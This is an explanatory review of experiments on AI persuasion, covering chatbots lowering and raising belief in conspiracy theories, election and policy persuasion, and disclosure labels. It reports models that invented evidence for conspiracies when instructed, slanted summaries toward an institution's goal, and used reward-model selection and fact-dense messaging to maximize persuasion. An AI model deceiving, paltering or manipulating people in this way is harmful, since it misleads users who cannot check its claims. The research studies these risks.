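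In a second experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, some participants received a single message tailored to their reasons instead of a dialogue. Compared with a control group, confidence fell by 13.1 points after a dialogue and by 10.3 after the single message. The message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. More people dropped out of the dialogue than the single-message version, and assuming that no dropout's confidence changed raises the figure to about 82%.

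In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation was far more persuasive than a single line without arguments. Most of that advantage seems to disappear when one message contains arguments fitted to the person. Such a message also takes less time than a three-round chat, so it could reach people who would not finish a conversation.

### Facts as the active ingredient

In the version without facts, the AI could still tell people their theory was false, but it was instructed not to use evidence or reasoned argument. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Of the people whose belief started above 50, 5.7% ended below 50, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue.

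The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had no control group, so some of the 3.8-point drop with the AI without facts may not have come from persuasion. In the second experiment, the control group's ratings fell by 1.4 points. If ratings in the first experiment would have fallen by the same amount anyway, the AI without facts lowered belief by about 2.4 points and the standard AI by about 9.5, which means roughly three-quarters of the standard AI's effect depended on evidence and argument.

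The true share could be somewhat lower, because the AI replaced the facts with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of the conversations without facts, its first message asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Someone who thinks the government planned those attacks may resent being asked to consider the victims. If such appeals backfired, part of the gap is due to them rather than to the missing facts.

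Whether the AI gives any facts seems to matter more than how many it gives. When the AI kept its replies short, it wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer factual claims, with no sign of a weaker effect. The short replies also had much less of the standard AI's friendly, rapport-building language, so warmth doesn't seem to have been essential either.

Costello and colleagues also had another AI model rate which strategies appeared in each conversation. Confidence fell further when the AI's first message relied more on evidence or cited more sources, while rapport and storytelling made no clear difference. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers didn't assign those differences at random. If a theory were easier to refute, the AI would have more facts to cite and would also find it easier to lower confidence.

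A professional fact-checker evaluated claims the AI made in the 2024 experiments and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But arguments only have to look like good evidence to persuade people, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI can also substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories.

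### Whether people need to think the partner is an AI

People might accept a rebuttal from an AI because they think it has no political agenda, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 participants. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the AI wrote in a more human style.

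Neither change made a significant difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and confidence in other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5.

Not everyone believed the label. Of the people who were told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues do not give an interval for the effect of the label, but a rough estimate from their other results suggests that a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely. A smaller difference in either direction is still possible.

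A separate research group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concludes in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots lower these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI. The AI label may even make the chatbots less effective.

The conversations lowered belief somewhat more among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues pooled the two 2024 experiments with the second one in *Just the Facts* and found that the effect grew by about 2 points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust. Even among people with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below the average, belief fell by 10.7 points.

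### Other theories and other samples

Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20% in the 2024 experiments, by 14% and 18% in the two *Just the Facts* experiments, and by 12% in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, whose conversations had only two rounds. The experiments used different AI models and recruited people in different ways, so these figures don't show whether newer models persuade better.

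Claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election are a harder case because they are tied to party loyalty. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed such claims. One version of the AI tailored information to the person's claim, and another also appealed to the person's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. The two versions did not differ significantly, which fits the view that the information accounts for most of the effect.

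The people who denied the election result most strongly changed the most. But they also had the most room to move down, and regression to the mean tends to lower extreme ratings like theirs, so they were not necessarily the easiest to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, the effect did not clearly depend on how strongly people believed at the start. People who called their theory very important to their worldview moved by 9.8 points relative to the control group, while the others moved by 14.7, but this difference could be due to chance.

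Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to much older theories, closely tied to religious and ethnic prejudice, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Their preregistered experiment had 1,224 participants and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that argued for right and wrong answers in the paid quiz. Belief again fell substantially. Like most of the follow-up work, this experiment shares authors with the original, which makes the few results from Dartmouth and from Ballot's group more valuable.

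Results from volunteers are less clear. Costello and his co-authors opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could try the procedure. Dollman (2025) reports in *Debunkbot Analysis* that the site drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first months, most of whom left without finishing a conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The site had no control group. Its users were mostly highly educated Democrats, and some users were probably joking.

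Their answers also show that people use a scale from 0 to 100 loosely. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to answer 100 both before and after. Taken literally, an answer of 100% means that no evidence could change the person's mind, yet some people who began at 100 ended at 0. Others answered 50 both times, perhaps because they never touched the slider, which started at 50. The average drops in these experiments are therefore better evidence that people became less sure than of how far their probabilities fell.

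## Conversations that raised belief in conspiracy theories

Few people can check the facts an AI gives them during a short chat. The AI that lowered belief in conspiracy theories relied mostly on specific factual claims, so an AI that made equally specific claims for a conspiracy might raise belief just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* is an earlier version of the same paper.)

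Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. As in the experiments that lowered belief, an AI condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The typical conversation lasted five or six minutes in the first three experiments and almost ten in the fourth.

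### Why the researchers chose uncertain people

Only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75 could take part. Someone who starts at 80 can rise by at most 20 points but fall by 80, so a study of firm believers would make arguments against a theory look stronger even if both sides were equally persuasive. Someone who starts at 50 has equal room to move in both directions, and a rise or fall of the same number of points from there is the same size of change in log-odds.

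Because of this choice, the experiments also can't show whether an AI could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory or make a firm believer surer.

Participants picked the theories themselves, so not all of them were clearly false. One common topic was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. An AI arguing for such a theory wasn't necessarily arguing for something false, so the experiments are an imperfect test of whether truth is more persuasive than falsehood.

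### Similar averages in both directions

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The researchers told it to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. For someone whose starting belief is a probability of 50%, the rise multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and the fall divides them by about 1.6.

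None of the four experiments had a control group that received no persuasion. Random assignment makes the 25.7-point gap between the two groups trustworthy, but not its split into a rise and a fall. If ratings would have drifted down by 1.4 points anyway, as they did in the control group of *Just the Facts*, the AI raised belief by 15.0 points and lowered it by only 10.7. If they would have drifted up by the same amount, it raised belief by 12.2 points and lowered it by 13.5. The experiments could therefore miss a small difference between how much the AI raised belief and how much it lowered it.

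Belief changed by 40 points or more in the AI's direction for 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. That 16% must account for at least 6.4 points (0.16 × 40) of the 12.1-point average change, which leaves an average of less than 7 points for everyone else. When the AI argued for the theory, the 93% who made smaller moves could have averaged more than 11 points. Arguments for a conspiracy seem to have persuaded many people slightly, while arguments against it convinced some and had little effect on the rest, possibly because a single fact can rule out a theory but suggestive evidence can rarely prove one.

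In the second experiment, 814 people talked with the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, and its safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by roughly 12 points when the model argued for the theory, based on the researchers' comparisons between experiments. Again, neither arguing for the theory nor arguing against it was clearly more effective.

Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent AI users moved less. Political views had no clear relationship with how far people moved. Which theory they discussed mattered more. The estimated gap in belief between hearing the case for and the case against was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 points for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51. These comparisons were exploratory.

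### When truth has an advantage

In the paid quiz, too, false arguments worked about as well as true ones. But Jones and colleagues found that whether they do depends on how sure people are. They pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with someone's answer to a reasoning question, excluding those where the AI's earlier record could have affected the result. The AI changed people's answers 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

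The advantage of arguing for the truth came almost entirely from confident people. It was an estimated 1 percentage point or so at a confidence of 50 and about 17 points at 90. Among people who were right, an estimated 82% gave in to false arguments at a confidence of 50, compared with 60% at 90. Confidence made much less difference among people who were wrong, with an estimated 83% giving in at 50 and 77% at 90.

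Participants' initial uncertainty could explain the even result in the conspiracy experiments. Jones and colleagues treat a confidence of 0 as a pure guess, so a confidence of 50 corresponds to a 75% chance of being right. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments started between 25 and 75, the range where Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for truth. People who know little about a question have little to check an argument against. However, the researchers did not assign confidence at random, and people may be most confident about questions where false arguments are easier to spot.

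The persuader's skill may matter as well. In another of their experiments, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Arguing for a false answer may reduce people's success more than an AI's, but the difference between the two drops (32 and 15 percentage points) was not significant.

Some of the apparent truth advantage also arose because the AI systems conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a right one. When Jones and colleagues removed these cases from the pooled data, the overall advantage shrank by about a fifth and fell just short of statistical significance. An advantage that comes from concessions depends on how developers train a model and can disappear with the next version, as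 GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

### Telling the AI to use only accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then repeated the second experiment with 818 new people, this time telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by just 4.6 points when the AI argued for the theory, but still fell by 11.0 points when the AI argued against it.

Belief rose less than in the previous experiment partly because the AI sometimes failed to argue for the theory. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to do so, it made no real attempt, and it often ended up arguing against the theory by bringing up accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall rise to be 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 7.9 points in the rest, which is 64% of the rise in the previous experiment when the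 AI did as instructed. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the drop from about 12 points to 4.6, and the AI's failure to argue for the theory accounts for the rest.

The researchers did not preregister this experiment or randomly assign participants to the accuracy instruction. They compared an earlier sample, with an average age of 59, to a later one, with an average age of 48. But arguments against the theories were no less persuasive in the later sample, as they should have been if its participants were simply harder to persuade.

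### How accurate claims can still mislead

False claims that the AI still made under the accuracy instruction were not the main source of its remaining persuasive effect. The researchers had an AI model with web access score each factual claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and counted claims scoring below 40 as false. Even in the first experiment, where the AI was free to invent evidence, only 26.5% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims for a theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 under the accuracy instruction. Theories with some real support may be easier to defend accurately, so these figures do not prove that an AI can keep to accurate claims without becoming less persuasive.

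Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying and from staying silent about something relevant. For example, an AI arguing that a second gunman fired at President Kennedy could truthfully say that a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that there was probably a conspiracy. It could leave out that the committee relied heavily on an analysis of a sound recording, and that a panel of scientists later rejected that analysis.

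Almost any famous event produces a few odd coincidences and early mistakes. An AI told to argue for a conspiracy will find them whether or not the conspiracy happened, so by Bayes' rule, hearing them should change a listener's mind very little. Listeners who don't know that the AI chose its facts to support one side will change their minds too much, even if they confirm every fact.

An AI can also slant a summary without leaving anything out. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, asked 12 AI models and model settings to summarize the same six facts about a decision, three in favor and three against. They then asked again after telling the model what an institution wanted, for example more people to sign up. The models still rarely dropped facts, but they tended to put the favorable ones earlier and describe the facts more flatteringly. A maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just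 $8,900". For every 100 pairs of one favorable and one unfavorable fact, the favorable fact came first in about 4 to 17 more pairs than it did without the institution's goal, depending on the model. The researchers did not test whether this changed readers' decisions.

Accurate but misleading claims may do more total harm than false ones if more people see them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Biased news can be more dangerous than fake news on social media* describes research on vaccine stories on Facebook. Stories that fact-checkers had marked as false were more persuasive per reader, but accurate stories that cast doubt on vaccines had a larger overall effect because they reached far more people.

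### Newer models and refusals

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers kept the developers' normal safeguards but again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for |
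|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Fell | 21.4% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini moved belief by an average of about 20 points in each direction, so here too neither side had a general advantage. These shifts were larger than in the earlier experiments. But the conversations were also longer, the models wrote at least twice as many words, and the participants were younger than in the first two experiments, so the larger shifts don't show that newer models are more persuasive.

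GPT-5.2 gave very different results. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. On average, people assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory believed it less afterward. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions without a special prompt, but the other three developers had not trained their models to do so. All four models are now out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

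Models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, but it raised belief at least as much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly found that telling a model to make up information did not significantly change how persuasive it was. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

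Whether a model will argue for something harmful also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Claude's refusals evidently did not extend to conspiracy theories.

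All of these models had instructions to persuade, unlike most people's chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when asked about them. The conspiracy experiments show what someone who controls the instructions could do, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a person asks an ordinary chatbot about a conspiracy theory.

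### What people would post, and whom they trusted

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The results differed sharply depending on whether the AI argued for or against the theory. After the AI argued against it, the share of participants who said they would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who said they would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

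Arguments for a theory had much less effect on posting than arguments against it. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models followed their instructions, arguments against a theory shifted posting about three times as far as arguments for it. Including GPT-5.2's refusals, the ratio is 28 to 1, mainly because the smaller effect was so close to zero.

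Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. Arguments against a theory reduced people's willingness to share it even when their private belief did not fall. The researchers doubt that participants were simply trying to please them. If they had been, the AI's arguments for a theory should have raised both their stated belief and their stated willingness to share it, but only belief rose substantially. However, participants may also have wanted to look responsible, which could have kept their stated willingness to share from rising without affecting belief. Nobody published anything, so the experiment does not show what people would do on a real platform.

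People did not seem to sense that an AI was misleading them. In their abstract and discussion, the researchers write that participants found the AI that argued for conspiracies more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, and trusted AI more after talking to it. One passage in their results reports the opposite, with higher ratings for the AI that argued against conspiracies. The difference in trust reported there is about 0.09 standard deviations, so misleading people did not reduce their trust in AI much under either account.

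### Correcting the false claims

Before participants left the study, the researchers corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. These participants first read that the AI might have lied to them. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o that had the whole earlier conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim. Afterward, their average belief in the conspiracy was lower than before the first conversation.

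This is encouraging, but the false claims may still have affected people whose ratings ended below where they started. The correction was in effect a second conversation, this time against the theory, and belief fell by 12 points among people who had heard only the case against it. Participants who ended slightly below their starting point may therefore still believe the theory more than if the AI had never argued for it. Participants had also just learned that the researchers had exposed them to false claims, which made it obvious which answer the researchers hoped to see.

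In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also got a correction of any false claims the AI had made. Their belief in the theory stayed lower, which suggests the drop had not depended on those claims.

Outside a study, a correction usually comes later, if at all, and whoever provides it rarely knows exactly what the person heard. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes older research on the "continued influence effect", in which false claims go on shaping people's reasoning after a retraction, especially if nobody offers another explanation for what happened. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), fact-checks in four countries still made beliefs more accurate two weeks later, but other fact-checks, about COVID-19, lost their effect within weeks.

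A careful debriefing can work for at least a week. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up with 1,547 people who had read fake news stories about COVID-19 and then been debriefed in detail. A week later, they believed the stories less than they had in the original study, and the stories' small effects on their health plans were gone. However, *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* says there is little evidence that debriefings work, even though researchers routinely rely on them.

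Participants in the conspiracy experiments received a correction immediately, so the results cannot show how long a false belief would last without one. The drop in belief in the 2024 experiments lasted at least two months. Testing whether a rise lasts as long would mean leaving people misled for that time, which would be hard to justify ethically.

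## Political persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of people

Researchers can track changes in political opinion over time more easily than new beliefs in conspiracy theories, because most policy questions have no correct answer that they would feel obliged to give participants at the end of a study.

The largest experiments of this kind are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their co-authors published in *Science* in 2025. They ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 AI models and 707 policy positions. They report 76,977 participants, but this represents 42,357 different people because many joined more than one experiment.

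Each participant got one position, such as that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They rated it, explained their rating, talked with an AI instructed to win their support for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from home.

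Support for the positions ended about 9.4 points higher than in the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 15.2 points.

These are attitude ratings, not probabilities. Each rating is the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100: whether the person supports the policy, whether it is a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. Only the last question is about what would happen, and people probably don't treat it as a separate prediction. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which used a three-question scale from the same research, people gave very similar answers to all three questions. A 9-point rise therefore doesn't show how much people's expectations about the policy changed.

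### What made the AI more persuasive

The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the participant. The table shows how many points each change added to the average shift.

| Change | Added shift | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | |
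| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | about 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The estimate for computing power comes from a trend across 17 models, and the trend was clear only among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way. Among commercial models, a tenfold increase in computing power added an estimated 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differed by slightly more than the 3.2 points that the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. How a developer trains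 a model after the initial stage can therefore matter more than the model's size.

The researchers also tried to train models to persuade. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations barely made them more persuasive. Perhaps many of those conversations had succeeded because of the participant rather than anything the AI wrote, which would have left the models little to learn.

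Using a second model to choose replies worked better. The researchers trained this model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the main model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted score. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

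Safeguards on the leading commercial models therefore can't prevent this kind of persuasion, because someone could run a small model that has none. But they would also need a good reward model, and few people have the tens of thousands of conversations with measured attitude changes needed to train one.

Personalization had a small effect, given how much people have worried about it. In the first experiment, the AI got the participant's starting rating and their reasons for it. In the later ones, it could also get details such as age, education and party. No version of personalization added more than 1 point. However, an AI without this information could still respond to whatever the person wrote during the conversation, so the small effect of adding a profile doesn't show that adapting to the person is useless.

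The experiments compared eight strategies that the AI was instructed to use, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and "deep canvassing" (drawing out someone's views before offering arguments). Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than just telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. People may respond differently when a human uses these techniques, since an AI has no personal experiences to share and may seem less sincere when it expresses sympathy.

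To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best options, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved people who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

### More claims and more false ones

The AI models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all versions of the AI, and 75% among the commercial models.

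The researchers assigned the strategies at random, but not the number of claims. An AI told to use evidence may also write more clearly or sound more expert, so adding a claim to a message might not by itself add 0.30 points.

In *Just the Facts*, shortening the AI's replies removed about a third of its roughly 13 claims, with no sign of a weaker effect. At 0.30 points per claim, the effect would have shrunk by about 1.3 points. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size, so its result is compatible with the 0.30-point estimate.

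The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The AI's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84). But all of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for the models that made the most claims.

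The most persuasive models were less accurate when told to use facts. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The instruction also increased the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. The number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation would therefore have risen from about two to nine or ten.

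Other changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. Choosing the most persuasive reply lowered the share by 2.2 points in the open models. In the 500 conversations picked for maximum persuasion, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, almost twice the average.

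But more persuasive models weren't always less accurate. Among the open models with the same chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations also raised the accuracy of the models' claims by 4.9 percentage points without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. A developer might therefore be able to make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate.

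The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Among versions of the AI that made the same total number of claims, the less accurate ones were no more persuasive. The errors more likely arose because a model that had to produce 25 facts in nine minutes ran out of ones it could state reliably. David Rand, who worked on both the UK experiments and the election experiments below, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth.

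But false claims can do harm even if they don't make a conversation more persuasive. Someone who hears ten of them may believe them all, whether or not their view of the policy changes. The UK researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the individual claims. If they had asked how probable each claim was before and after the conversation, they could have measured whether people ended up better or worse informed.

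### Elections in three countries and a ballot measure

Voters usually know more and feel more strongly about presidential candidates than about an obscure policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs.

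In the US experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations shifted preferences about 2 to 3 points toward the candidate the AI supported. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate and in conversations about policy rather than personality.

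The US experiment had no neutral control group, so the effect is best read as the gap between people who heard the case for Trump and people who heard the case for Harris. Based on Lin and colleagues' follow-up figures, this gap was about 2.9 points. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.5 points compared with a neutral chat, far less than the 9.4 points in the UK.

Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose each candidate after talking with the AI that supported that candidate, minus the percentage who did so after talking with the AI that supported the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI, which used facts.

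| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These changes are differences in the share of people who picked a candidate. Lin and colleagues call them changes in the "probability" of voting for that candidate, but no participant stated a probability.

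The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the US. American voters had been hearing about Trump for years, and few were undecided between two such different candidates. Vargiu and Nai report shifts of more than 10 points in the Massachusetts experiment, where people had probably thought much less about the question. That experiment had only about 500 participants, split into six groups, so its estimates are less precise.

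Facts mattered here too, though not equally for every candidate. When Lin and colleagues told the AI in the Canadian experiment to avoid facts and evidence, the share of people who would vote for Poilievre rose by 2.5 percentage points after they heard the case for him, compared with 7.2 points without that instruction. The instruction made no clear difference for Carney.

The models were told to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models have learned. The difference in accuracy didn't give either side a consistent advantage. The right-leaning candidate gained slightly more than the left-leaning one in Canada and slightly less in the US and Poland, and none of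 these differences is large compared with the uncertainty.

One question in these experiments was close to a probability judgment. Participants rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 ("definitely will not vote") to 100 ("definitely will vote"). Unlike a preference for a candidate, this answer can turn out right or wrong. After talking with an AI that supported their own candidate, Trump supporters raised their answer by 2.6 points and Harris supporters by 2.4. More than half of them had started at 100 and couldn't go higher.

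The results on turnout were weaker elsewhere. The Canadian experiment showed no clear overall effect, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote. People also tend to overstate how likely they are to vote, so a higher stated likelihood may be less accurate. Researchers could check this by comparing the answers with official records of who voted.

### How much was left after a month

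The UK researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, measured against the control group, had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another. This means 36% and 42% of the original effects remained.

A conversation's advantage over a written message had almost disappeared by then. The effect of the 200-word message fell by about half, from 6.1 to 3.0 points, and the conversation was ahead by only about 0.2 points, give or take nearly 2. People may have agreed with the AI partly because it is awkward to keep disagreeing during a conversation, and this part of the effect would fade quickly. For lasting influence, the 3 points that remained matter more than the initial gap between the two formats.

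At the end of the first survey, the participants had also read that an AI designed to persuade had written the messages, along with encouragement to think about why their views had changed. More of the effect might have lasted if they hadn't read this.

Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants more than a month later and reported that about a third of the original effect remained. But they calculated this differently, using each person's change during the first survey to predict how far that person was from their starting point at the follow-up, rather than comparing the groups. For each point of immediate change, people were on average 0.34 points from where they had started, which the researchers interpreted as 34% retention.

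This method can show retention even if the AI persuaded nobody. Suppose a person's settled preference is 70, but they happen to answer 66 the first time. Their next two answers will probably both be closer to 70, so it will look as though they changed their mind and the change lasted. If nobody were persuaded and all three answers measured a settled opinion with random errors and equal accuracy, the method would give retention of about 50%. Taking the first answer into account, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. Their simulations didn't reveal it because the simulated first answers contained no error.

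Comparing the groups avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, less than 1 point and not significantly different from zero. These figures are uncertain, as the results for vote choice show. The effect on choosing Harris was almost unchanged at the follow-up (3.0 percentage points), while the effect on choosing Trump was close to zero (0.04 points). The effects of arguments for one candidate are unlikely to last that much better than those for the other, so much of this difference is probably chance.

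Dropout could also make the persuasion effect look more lasting than it was. In the US experiment, 6% of those who had answered the opening questions left before the end, and 16% of those who finished didn't return for the follow-up. When Lin and colleagues assumed that the people who didn't return had gone back to their original preference, their estimate of how much of the effect remained fell from 34% to 25%.

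In the UK experiments, only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants left before giving their second rating, and counting their opinions as unchanged made almost no difference to the immediate effects. But the retention figures of 36% to 42% include only people who answered the follow-up. If, for example, a fifth of participants had not returned and had kept none of the effect, retention would have been about 29% to 34%.

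The UK experiments therefore give good evidence that some of the change in political attitudes lasts for a month, and the US experiment adds little to that evidence. In both countries, much less of the change lasted than in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, perhaps because opposing sides keep campaigning on political issues. A person's attitude can return to its old level even if they haven't forgotten or rejected anything the AI told them.

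### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this makes chatbots less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that ran on a GPT-5.6 model and argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers chose 60 policies for which the earlier UK experiments had found relatively large effects, and told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence.

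They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the same chat:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no noticeable difference, and the results rule out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. The label added little to what people already knew. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterward that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

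Revealing the chatbot's aim cut the shift in attitudes by about half. People who saw its instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they wrote slightly more messages and didn't leave sooner.

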